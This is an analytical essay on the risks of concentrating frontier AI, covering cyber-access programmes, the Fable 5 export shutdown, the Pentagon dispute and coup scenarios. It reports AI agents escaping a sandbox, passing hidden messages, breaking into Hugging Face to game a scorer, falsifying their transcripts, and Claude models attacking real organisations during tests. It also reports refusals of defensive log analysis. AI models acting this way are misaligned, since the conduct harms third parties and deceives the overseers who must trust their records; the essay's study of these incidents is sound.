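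On 1 September OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. OpenAI uses that label for a model that can, without human help, find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working exploits for them, or carry out a new kind of attack when given only a broad goal. The first testers with full access included the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure, according to Fortune (2026), but OpenAI declined to name the companies.

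Astra went on general sale with its standard safeguards. OpenAI had planned to extend its advanced cyber abilities to Daybreak Blue, but its current rules still reserve them for Red. In October Anthropic opened a comparable scheme with three tiers, set out in its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), and moved Glasswing's members into the highest tier. The two companies now have similar requirements but set different limits for individuals.

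| | Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | OpenAI's Daybreak |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | Lowest tier only, which includes current Mythos models | Blue only, without Astra's reduced refusals |
| Checks on individuals | Photo ID and possibly a live selfie | Identity check, paid plan and a physical security key |
| Checks on organisations that test attacks | Proof of expertise, background checks and secure accounts | Separate approval, stronger verification and access controls |
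| Limits on users | 75 in the middle tier, 25 in the highest | Only users and projects that the organisation enables |
| Logging | Anthropic keeps data from all members, with some exemptions | OpenAI monitors use, and approval does not exempt members from data retention |
| Work for outside customers | Needs a second approval | Not under Daybreak, but a partner programme exists |

An independent researcher who qualifies with both companies can therefore use Anthropic's strongest models with relaxed safeguards for defensive work, but not OpenAI's. Anthropic prohibits some uses in every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and physical damage.

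### The argument for a few accountable firms

These programmes follow much of the argument for the frontier-champion strategy. If a few firms host the most dangerous models, they can monitor users and cut off anyone who misuses the models. The firms have only a few sets of weights to guard, and the government has only a few firms to supervise. Defenders can also find and repair flaws before attackers have a comparable model.

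*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, makes the security part of this argument most forcefully. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. The three want governments to control advanced AI somewhat like the materials for nuclear weapons, by tracking chips, protecting model weights from theft and requiring safeguards against misuse by terrorists.

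In its 2024 annual report, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach artificial general intelligence first. The programme would give long-term contracts to leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reject the idea because they expect rivals to sabotage an overt American bid for dominance rather than wait to lose. Anyone who wants to concentrate AI for security therefore has to decide whether a national race would make the chosen firms safer or turn them into targets.

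The argument depends on keeping the model's weights from thieves. Glasswing offers little evidence on whether they stayed secure, because an undetected theft would look the same as no theft. Offering the model through three outside clouds as well as Anthropic's own service probably also gave thieves more places to try.

Anthropic is technically able to cut off users, as it showed in June when it suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone after a US export order. Its rules also let it narrow or withdraw a member's access at its sole discretion. But cutting off a member protects the public only if Anthropic notices the misuse early enough, because a member who has already obtained a working exploit keeps it after losing the account. Anthropic's public accounts of Glasswing describe no case in which it expelled a member for misuse.

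To detect misuse, the host has to keep records and recognise the signs in them. Anthropic began keeping all traffic to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days, partly to catch attacks spread over many innocent-looking requests. But even complete records can't always reveal misuse. When a bank's tester asks for an exploit against the bank's login page, her request looks the same as one from a thief who has stolen her account. The companies therefore rely heavily on knowing who is typing, so it makes sense that they require security keys and, for software, short-lived passwords.

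The claim that fewer parties are easier to supervise holds for developers but less well for users. Glasswing grew from about 50 partners to about 200 in two months, and Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need the best cyber tools. The US government helps to review applications for the highest tier and Anthropic handles the rest, so the company is in effect licensing users. Someone still has to supervise Anthropic, which decided for itself that Fable was safe to sell, and failures in the labs' own testing came to light in July.

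### Who gets to be a defender

Critics object that private companies now choose the winners in cybersecurity. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described access to models as a new source of competitive advantage, alongside talent, data and infrastructure. Two of Glasswing's first partners, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products, and competitors outside the programme had to use weaker models. Google and Amazon, both investors in Anthropic, were also among the first partners. Fortune reported that OpenAI regards sales to defenders as a critical source of revenue.

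The best reply is that almost anyone would have begun with a similar list, because Apple, Google and Microsoft make the operating systems and browsers that most people use. A fix to one of those products protects far more people than a fix to a small company's website. That is a better argument for the list than for Anthropic's right to choose it. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body with public and private members might eventually take over such work. Since October, applicants have been able to read the criteria, and those Anthropic rejects can reapply after seven days, but the rules describe no appeal to anyone outside the company.

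Smaller defenders also had to wait. The medical clinic that wants to turn dictation into notes would never have qualified for Glasswing in April. It could still benefit from a safer browser or version of Linux if it installed the updates, but nobody in the programme was going to check the booking software that a local contractor had written for it. The contractor could have scanned that software with a public model or, from August, with Mythos 5 if it paid for a business plan.

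For foreign defenders, the wait had more to do with politics. The countries on the Financial Times' list, from Canada and Germany to Japan and India, are mostly American allies or close partners, though a hospital in Kenya or Brazil runs much of the same software and faces many of the same criminals. Anthropic says it wants to reach much further abroad, and its fixes to open-source code are available everywhere. But Washington can order Anthropic to stop serving a foreign bank that has built its defences around Mythos.

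### How long the head start lasts

A head start helps with a particular flaw only if, before it ends, defenders can find, check, report and fix the flaw and users can install the patch. Suppose Mythos finds a flaw on the first day, reviewers take two months to reach it, the maintainer patches it in two weeks, and most users install the patch over the next three months. The flaw stays dangerous for five and a half months, even though the model found it in a day. Publishing the patch can increase the danger for a while, since an attacker can compare the old code with the new and work out what was wrong.

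Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI had one, Astra, by September. OpenAI also restricted its model's hacking abilities, so defenders may have kept their lead over criminals even though Anthropic lost its lead over a competitor. Defenders lose their lead when a model this capable reaches attackers without working safeguards, whether through an open release, a theft or a jailbreak. Open-weight models lag by four months on average. If that lag applied to hacking, it would be shorter than the wait in the example.

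The repairs are going more slowly than that. Anthropic's count of patched open-source flaws rose from 421 at about the start of September to 629 two months later, or roughly 100 a month. At that rate, maintainers would need about three and a half years to clear the 4,458 reports still open. The actual time is probably shorter, because Anthropic misses some patches and some of the reports are mistaken. Jim Sherlock of the security firm ProCircular warned in Help Net Security's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 150 organizations in more than 15 countries* (2026) that teams that cannot handle the volume of new findings will end up with a giant backlog.

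A short head start is still useful if defenders use it to fix the flaws that could hurt the most people, as Mozilla apparently did with Firefox. But Anthropic's support has gone mainly to work that its models already do well. It promised $100 million in credits in April and another $35 million in August for open-source security, compared with $4 million in donations. The newer credits can pay for a model to draft patches, but not for volunteers' time to check them. A government that adopted this strategy would probably gain more by paying maintainers than by extending the head start for another few months.

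## The Fable 5 shutdown of June 2026

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and switched it off for every customer three days later. The Commerce Department had ordered the company to deny all foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and to Mythos 5, the same model without the cyber safeguards. Anthropic had at first limited the Mythos line to selected cyber defenders because of its hacking capabilities. The order followed a report that someone had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards.

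The report came from Amazon, according to Fortune (2026). Amazon researchers testing Fable found a jailbreak that gave users information they could use in a cyberattack, and Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. Fortune attributed this to two unnamed sources. The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* adds that other technology executives gave similar warnings.

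Amazon's interests point both ways, because it competes with Anthropic but, as its investor and host, also stood to lose money from a ban.

Accounts of the next day, Friday 12 June, differ. In *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026), an official said the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1pm, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and cited a "national security threat" without explaining it. The written order arrived at 5:21pm, and by about 10pm users had lost access to Fable.

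### Why Anthropic could not comply user by user

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including those who worked for the company. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the order did not require a general shutdown. Anthropic cut off all users because it had no other quick way to be sure of complying.

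The difficulty came from American rules on *deemed exports*, under which a company can export technology without sending anything abroad. If an engineer in Texas shows controlled source code to an Indian colleague at the next desk, the law treats this as an export to India. Permanent residents normally count as Americans under these rules, but Anthropic's summary of the order mentioned no such exception.

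The rule suits blueprints and source code, which an employer hands to people it knows. The host of an AI model usually knows much less about its users. It may have an email address, a payment card and a country, but none of these proves citizenship. Business customers make the problem worse because their software often sends requests through an API on behalf of many people. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, in a version carried by Mondaq, warned that companies might have to control every internal tool and autonomous agent that passes prompts or code to a restricted model.

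Suppose a bank in Chicago uses a coding agent that runs on Fable. A Canadian contractor reports a bug in the afternoon, and the agent works on it overnight. Anthropic sees only requests from the bank's account. For Anthropic to comply user by user, the bank would have to record the nationality of everyone whose work might reach the agent, and Anthropic would have to trust those records. Setting this up would take weeks at best, but Anthropic had only a few hours. Checking the members of a small programme like Glasswing would have been easier than checking the public.

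Greenberg Traurig called the order the first known US use of export controls on a specific frontier model. To prepare for another such order, a developer would need to know its users' nationalities, which would make its service more intrusive for everyone.

### The dispute over the jailbreak

The order did not specify the danger. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, gave the government's side on X (Fortune, 2026). He said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found the jailbreak, and that the administration had asked Dario Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model. According to Sacks, Amodei refused, and the administration then acted reluctantly.

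Anthropic replied that the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. In a demonstration the company reviewed, the model found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. Anthropic said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same work without a jailbreak. It argued that every developer's safeguards have narrow gaps of this kind, so a government that recalled models over them would halt nearly all new releases.

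The argument about the standard is strong, but outsiders couldn't judge the particular flaw because they had only the two sides' descriptions of it. Anthropic's is more detailed, but the company was defending its own product. Officials also had some reason to be nervous, because Anthropic had spent two months warning that models of this class were too dangerous for general release.

Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but it wanted officials to do so under a statute, through a process that was transparent, fair and based on technical facts. The letter, sent on a Friday evening, gave no reasons and fell well short of that standard.

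The government and Anthropic also arranged the models' return in private. On 26 June the department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, about 100 of them according to reports in Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls on both models, including those on deemed exports, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. In return, Anthropic had agreed to look actively for security risks, address them and cooperate with the government, according to a letter that Reuters saw and DW described.

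Anthropic claimed it was already doing much of this before the order, so it is hard to tell whether the 18 days made Fable safer. Lutnick also wrote, in a post quoted by Fortune (2026), that the government had been ensuring the model's "alignment" with American interests, which could involve much more than fixing a jailbreak.

### Who lost what

Businesses lost less than the scale of the shutdown suggests. Fable had been on sale for three days, so few customers could have depended on it yet, and Anthropic's other models, such as Opus 4.8, kept working. The customers most at risk were those whose software moved to the newest model automatically. The shutdown was a fairly mild case of concentrated failure. If the department had issued the same order against a model that hospitals and banks had used for a year, those institutions would have had one evening to find and test a replacement.

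Allied countries fared worse. Woodward and Rogoyski, academics at the University of Surrey, write in *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) that businesses and government users in these countries lost access without warning or contractual remedy. Access was partly restored on 26 June, but only for American organisations. Foreign members of Glasswing had to wait until July for Mythos 5, although they presumably kept the older Mythos Preview. They lost nearly three weeks of a head start that Anthropic expected to last 6 to 12 months.

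The order barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using their own company's best models. A British engineer at its San Francisco office, for example, could not have run Fable to test a repair to the safeguard that had caused the problem. The order was meant to reduce a security risk, but it probably made that risk harder for the company to fix.

If officials had issued a similar order against the developer of an open-weight model, the copy a clinic had already downloaded for dictation would have kept working. Officials could have told the developer to stop publishing new versions, and perhaps American websites to remove old ones. There is a separate dispute over whether export law applies to published weights at all.

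Downloaded models make the clinic independent, but nobody can correct every copy from outside, as Anthropic can with Fable. This hardly matters for a model that writes up consultations. If a model can break into the clinic's bank, though, supporters of a few supervised firms can fairly say that the June order worked as it should, because officials heard a warning on Thursday and the model was gone by Friday night.

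### The Pentagon and Anthropic's conditions

The export order was the second time in 2026 that the government used its powers against Anthropic. The company had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). In later talks, Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes.

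The talks failed. In February President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security, and in March the government formally declared the company a *supply-chain risk* under two statutes. Such a declaration lets the Pentagon remove a supplier's products and forbid contractors to use them on Pentagon work. Anthropic challenged each declaration in a different court, and the courts disagreed.

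| | Defence procurement law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court, San Francisco | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, August 2026 | For the Pentagon, 25 September 2026, by 2 to 1 |
| Main reason | The government was unlawfully punishing criticism | Anthropic could alter Claude, whatever its motives |
| Next step | Ruling still in effect in late September | Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case |

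In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government wanted to make a "public example" of Anthropic and had no real basis for expecting sabotage, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The D.C. judges, however, held that the law concerns what a supplier does, regardless of its motives. They did not doubt the company's "noble intentions", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

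The D.C. court's reasoning also matters for other developers. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military's version of Claude after delivery. The court found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates. It also relied on tasks that Claude had refused, even though Anthropic had later resolved those problems. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she did not think the law covered a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

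Nearly every developer of a closed model trains it, updates it and sets rules for its use. Supporters of the frontier-champion strategy count these powers among its main safeguards, but the majority treated them as a reason to exclude the supplier.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).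 In the meantime, contractors that rely on Claude for federal work risk breaching their contracts.

The Commerce Department thought Anthropic's safeguards on public use were too weak, while the Pentagon thought its restrictions on the military's own use were too strict. These complaints are compatible because they concerned different users, but in both disputes the government wanted the final say over what the model would do and for whom.

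The Pentagon has a reasonable argument that an AI company should not be able to veto lawful military operations. Voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company, and democracies normally keep this kind of power from private suppliers. The argument is weaker when the government responds to a refusal by also trying to keep the firm out of other companies' defence work, since it could have simply bought from another supplier.

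### Easier to supervise and easier to commandeer

Officials needed only one letter to remove Fable from the market because one company controlled every copy. With fewer firms, a government can more easily use this kind of control to enforce safety rules, favour its friends or obtain something it has no legal right to.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Forethought, a research group that studies the consequences of advanced AI, examines the extreme version. It starts from the fact that even dictators depend on soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse orders. AI that could do their jobs would remove this check if it obeyed one person. The head of an AI company might also train models to be secretly loyal to him, then use them to build their successors, so that the loyalty spread unnoticed. Or a few people might keep exclusive access to a model that was better than any human at hacking and planning.

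All of this requires AI far more capable than today's, and much of it requires armies and governments to hand their work over to machines. Forethought thinks the risk would be significantly higher if only one project were at the frontier, but still serious with several. It recommends that armies buy AI from more than one supplier, that outsiders audit models for hidden loyalties, and that several independent groups have access to the strongest systems. It also wants government contracts to prohibit helping with a coup.

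Anthropic's conditions were rules of roughly this kind, though they covered surveillance and weapons. The Pentagon's demand for all lawful uses may not meet the concern behind such rules, because in one of Forethought's scenarios a model obeys any legal instruction, including unethical ones that later make a coup possible.

Forethought weighed the case for centralisation in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). AGI (artificial general intelligence) is roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. A single project would end the race between western companies. It could also pool their chips and so increase the American lead over China, leaving more time to slow down at a dangerous moment. It would have fewer sites to protect and could use the government's best security.

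Each of these advantages has a possible drawback. Competing companies also check each other's models and publish safety research to look responsible. China might respond to an American project by pooling its own resources and trying harder to steal the weights. Forethought therefore expects centralisation to do more to keep weights from criminals than from China. Politicians who had justified the project as a race would also struggle to pause it.

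Forethought concludes that centralisation is probably harmful on balance, mainly because of its effect on power, but stresses how unsure it is. A single project would have no competitors with the expertise to expose wrongdoing or a commercial reason to sell strong models to everyone else. It would also be closer to the government, because the president can pay closer attention to one project than to five. Its designers could add checks, such as letting many firms sell access to the model, but a later government could remove them.

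American policy is far from a single project, but most of these considerations apply to some degree to a market with three or four leading firms. But the Pentagon dispute suggests that when the government has several suppliers, it can drop one that objects and buy from another. Competition may therefore prevent one company from monopolising the strongest AI without protecting any company's power to refuse. A company needs the courts for that protection, and so far Anthropic has won there once and lost once.

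In *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026), Grogan argues that open weights suit a government that wants control, because no supplier can withdraw a model that the government holds. His claim that open models have reached the frontier is doubtful, but this argument doesn't depend on it. A downloaded model protects a clinic from the state but also frees a defence ministry from a supplier's conditions, so anyone who favours open models as a check on power has to accept both effects.

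### The allies' hedge

Some allies were already trying to reduce their dependence before June. Canada set aside C$2 billion for domestic computing power in 2024, and the European Union announced plans for large AI computing centres in 2025. The shutdown gave them a concrete example of the risk they were trying to reduce. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that access to frontier AI is now a privilege that the state that produces it can withdraw in days, even from an ally.

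They do not think most countries can solve this by training their own frontier models. The cost of the leading models grows by two to three and a half times each year, and the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run them. They recommend that allies combine cheaper measures: negotiating guarantees of access, running models on computers in their own countries, pooling resources with their neighbours and training more specialists. Allies should also keep up ordinary security, since most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings such as unpatched software and default passwords.

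Open-weight models are the fallback if a guarantee fails. A finance ministry could use Claude on most days and keep a tested open model on its own machines in case the US government cuts off its access. The results would be weaker, but its staff could keep working.

Woodward and Rogoyski call this hedge more capable and more politically exposed than people assume. Chinese companies now lead in open-weight models, and in July American officials reportedly considered banning US businesses from using the Chinese ones. A bank in an allied country that relied on a Chinese model could face pressure from Washington, or lose American customers who weren't allowed to deal with it. The ministry also has no right to the next version, because a developer can stop publishing weights at any time, as Meta did with its flagship in April.

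An ally with a copy of the weights still depends on American hardware, and Washington already restricts exports of the best chips. Chips bought in advance would keep the model running through an 18-day interruption, but not through one lasting several years.

Allies could also share control over the technology itself. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explores a project that several governments would develop together, which could give allies a say before anyone cut them off. Forethought describes the series as work in progress and doesn't plan to pursue most of it. For now, a negotiated promise from Washington and a downloaded model are more realistic. An ally would be wise to get both, because the promise covers the better models and the download still works if Washington breaks it.

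## The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026

On 16 July 2026, the model-sharing platform Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI system had broken into its servers over a weekend. The company had reported the break-in to law enforcement but did not know who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own models had broken in (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*).

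OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can attack software. It had switched off some of its usual safeguards to see what the models could do without them. It launched tens of thousands of *agents*, copies of a model that each carry out a task on a computer. It meant to keep every agent in a *sandbox*, a machine sealed off from the internet and from other agents. About 95% of the agents that took part in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

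*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) traces the attack to impossible tasks. Perhaps a third of ExploitGym's targets cannot be broken in the way the test prescribes. Agents stuck on these targets looked for ways to cheat, and some discovered that they could leave one another messages on an internal server that supplied software packages. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. They used flaws in the same server to reach the internet, where they found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed. Around 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find clues about how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked.

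Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers, but they assumed the scorer would also check how they had got them. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the break-in could not have improved their scores.

Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories and some internal data. Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered any public model or dataset. If the agents had altered a popular model, everyone who downloaded it could have received the altered version. An open ecosystem that distributes most of its models through one platform is therefore also vulnerable to a failure in one place.

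### The warnings inside OpenAI

OpenAI had several chances to stop the test before the break-in. OpenAI set out the dates in a technical report on 26 August:

| Date | What OpenAI's staff saw | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | The leaders of the July response did not learn how much this mattered |
| 27 June | An alert, which responders traced to ExploitGym agents using the package server as a message board | On-call staff advised that the test could continue |
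| 5 July | Agents had taken control of the server, which had crashed | Staff took it offline, revoked credentials, closed known holes and resumed testing two days later |
| 19 July | Unusual activity on the server's accounts | Staff began stopping the test and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

The June decision looks worst, because responders already knew that supposedly isolated agents were exchanging messages and let them carry on. Eight days later, the people dealing with the crash did not know that the message board existed. Some of OpenAI's staff had the information that the company needed, but it had not reached the people with the authority to act on it.

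Hugging Face discovered the break-in itself. OpenAI contacted the company on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Three days later, OpenAI staff investigating the alert about their own systems found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and connected the two incidents. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because of the break-in. OpenAI might well have traced the attack without Hugging Face's announcement, but only a week after the attack ended.

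OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concluded that the company had failed to extend the safeguards on its public products to all its internal tests. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's usual instructions and software could cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. It also estimated that its current monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI has refined its monitoring with the benefit of hindsight. OpenAI traced part of the problem to training, which had reinforced the models' habit of probing its systems for shortcuts.

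Many news reports described the models as having gone rogue. Woodward and Rogoyski object that this description shifts responsibility away from the people who disabled the safeguards and failed to isolate the test. They are right about responsibility, but they go too far in claiming that the models did what OpenAI had instructed. According to Wijk and colleagues, the instructions allowed only one specified way into each target, and many agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was not permitted. A few refused to take part, but of the 533 agents active on the message board as the attack accelerated, more than 90% joined. OpenAI therefore had to fix the models' training as well as the sandbox.

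Woodward and Rogoyski also warn that regulators pay too much attention to the terms on which developers release models to the public. This case strongly supports their warning. OpenAI never meant to release the research model, so a rule about releases, open or closed, would not have covered it.

### What accountability produced

After the break-in, the accountability that supporters of the frontier-champion strategy count on led OpenAI to take substantial steps. OpenAI identified itself within a day of finding the link, published the embarrassing June decision and gave outside researchers access to its records. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model, and it locked away the weights. In August it paused *reinforcement learning*, training that rewards a model for successful behaviour, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was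 still on hold when it published its findings.

OpenAI also now requires its most capable models to run under monitoring whenever they use tools in training or tests. If staff receive one of the most severe alerts and cannot show within 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the work.

The outside investigation was not fully independent. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI-safety group. They took no payment and spent six days at OpenAI, with access to transcripts from about 1,300 agents. But OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. The investigators and OpenAI also agreed to leave out the quality of the company's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs.

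Nearly all their data dated from 7 July or later, so they could not judge whether staff should have stopped the test in June. That is probably the most important question about OpenAI's conduct, and the public has only OpenAI's account to judge it by.

The transcripts were so long that the investigators needed GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. They caught some of its mistakes and could not rule out that it had lied to them. They also found that about 7% of the agents had successfully falsified parts of their own transcripts, apparently to test on a small scale a way to fool the scorer. The investigators acknowledge that these problems make their findings less certain. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation, including of the causes in training, could take weeks or months.

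Accountability did not prevent the break-in, make staff act on the warnings or help OpenAI notice the attack while it was happening. The company already had monitors and used them elsewhere, but the prospect of embarrassment was not enough to make it use them on this test. OpenAI also decided for itself what to pause and when to restart. A regulator with access to the company's alerts might have stopped the test in June, but only if the regulator's staff had judged the danger better than OpenAI's did.

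### Three developers and one contractor

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, which Anthropic published on 30 July 2026, reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations in six of those runs. The earliest cases dated from April. Anthropic managed to reach two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the break-ins.

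The models were told to find a hidden piece of information in a fictional company's network and, wrongly, that they had no internet access. They therefore treated the real systems they found as part of the exercise. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company. Opus 4.7 continued its attack after recognising that its target was real. A newer, unreleased model stopped when it reached the same conclusion, but three cases are too few to show that newer models behave better.

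Meta reported on 5 August that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had broken into an unnamed organisation during a similar test. OpenAI had reported another incident of its own the day before. The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) published a letter questioning how Meta contained its models and who could authorise weaker safeguards during tests.

All three companies used the same testing contractor, Irregular, which had left the models connected to the internet. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) adds that Irregular had given one fictional target a name that matched a real website. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular and admitted that both companies could have checked the connection or watched the tests more closely. ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* notes that Irregular also listed Google as a customer.

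The Hugging Face break-in was separate from the failure at Irregular. ComplexDiscovery points out that Irregular's environment was involved in a different OpenAI test. The agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped from OpenAI's own sandbox by exploiting unknown flaws, while the models at Irregular used a connection that someone had left open.

Still, three competing developers had depended on one contractor to keep dangerous tests contained. Shared dependence like this can undo much of the benefit of having several suppliers. Suppose a hospital pays two AI suppliers so that one can cover for the other, and each is unavailable 2% of the time. If their failures are independent, both are down together 0.04% of the time (0.02 × 0.02), or about three and a half hours a year.

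Now suppose that half of each supplier's failures come from a cause they share, such as the same cloud provider. The shared cause takes both suppliers down 1% of the time, and their remaining failures coincide only about 0.01% of the time. The hospital therefore has no service for roughly 1% of the year, or 88 hours, which is 25 times as long as before. A third supplier with the same weakness would hardly help, because the shared cause would take it down too.

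A customer or government therefore needs to know what its suppliers have in common as well as how many there are. The advantage of sharing is that a single repair can protect everyone. Irregular has since cut off internet access for all the models it tests, according to Semafor's unnamed source.

### The refusals and GLM-5.2

Hugging Face also met a different kind of shared failure, described in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), when it tried to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 actions. It first sent the material to leading models hosted by commercial providers. The log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not tell a victim from an attacker.

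Hugging Face then ran the analysis on its own servers with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.AI. The work took hours instead of the usual days. Because the model ran on Hugging Face's servers, the stolen credentials in the log did not have to leave those servers.

GLM-5.2 helped in the defence, but less than some reports suggested. Hugging Face credits it only with the analysis, whereas Fortune (2026) wrote that the company had used it to detect the attack. Hugging Face does not name the language model that helped its monitoring system flag the intrusion.

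The arithmetic for the hospital also applies here. If every hosted model refuses the same request for the same reason, a defender gains little by subscribing to a second one. GLM-5.2 helped because Hugging Face could run it without a provider's filter blocking its requests.

In a post quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026), White House adviser David Sacks concluded from the incident that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models perform without trouble. Hugging Face did not go that far, and wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". The refusals show that the filters were badly suited to emergencies, which is a reason to improve them or to exempt known defenders. But removing the limits for everyone would also help attackers.

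Trusted access might have solved the problem if Hugging Face had obtained it before the attack. Even then, the company would have had to send live credentials to another firm's servers while still working out who had broken in. Hugging Face advises defenders to choose and vet in advance a capable model that they can run themselves. Few small organisations could follow that advice with a model as large as GLM-5.2. The medical clinic, for example, would probably have to pay a security company that had one ready.

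The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* treats the episode as a sign of a growing gap between American and Chinese open-weight models. One case cannot show that a gap is growing, and Hugging Face did not explain why it chose a Chinese model over an American one. Still, *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026) describes an awkward situation for Washington, in which an American model attacked an American company and the company turned to a Chinese model for help.

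### If the weights had been public

Open weights helped Hugging Face understand the break-in, but they would not have prevented it. A developer that plans to publish a model also has to find out what the model can do, which may mean testing it without safeguards. After publication, anyone with enough computing power can run the same test. OpenAI expects open models to match the abilities of its research model soon.

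Suppose a small security firm downloads such a model, runs its own version of ExploitGym over a weekend and fails to seal the sandbox, and the agents break into Hugging Face. Hugging Face would probably notice the intrusion, as it did in July, but it might never learn who was responsible, because the firm might not realise what had happened or might keep quiet, and nobody else would have its records. Nor could anyone lock away every copy of the model's weights, as OpenAI did with its own model.

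The cost of computing limits this danger for now. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some with budgets large enough to run for days, and few anonymous users could pay for that. But a smaller attack would need less computing, and the price of running AI of a given capability has fallen quickly.

This is a good reason to prefer that identifiable firms run the most dangerous models. But Anthropic is an identifiable firm too, and its models' three break-ins went unnoticed for up to three months because nobody had read the records closely enough. After OpenAI's disclosure gave Anthropic a reason to check the records, it found all three within two days of starting. A government that relies on a few firms should therefore require them to monitor such tests while they run and to report any escape promptly.

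## OpenAI's gpt-oss: testing a model before an irreversible release

On 5 August 2025, almost a year before its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI published the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. That April, it had updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, then restored the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not withdraw gpt-oss-120b in this way once people had downloaded the weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports more than 3 million downloads of the model a month.

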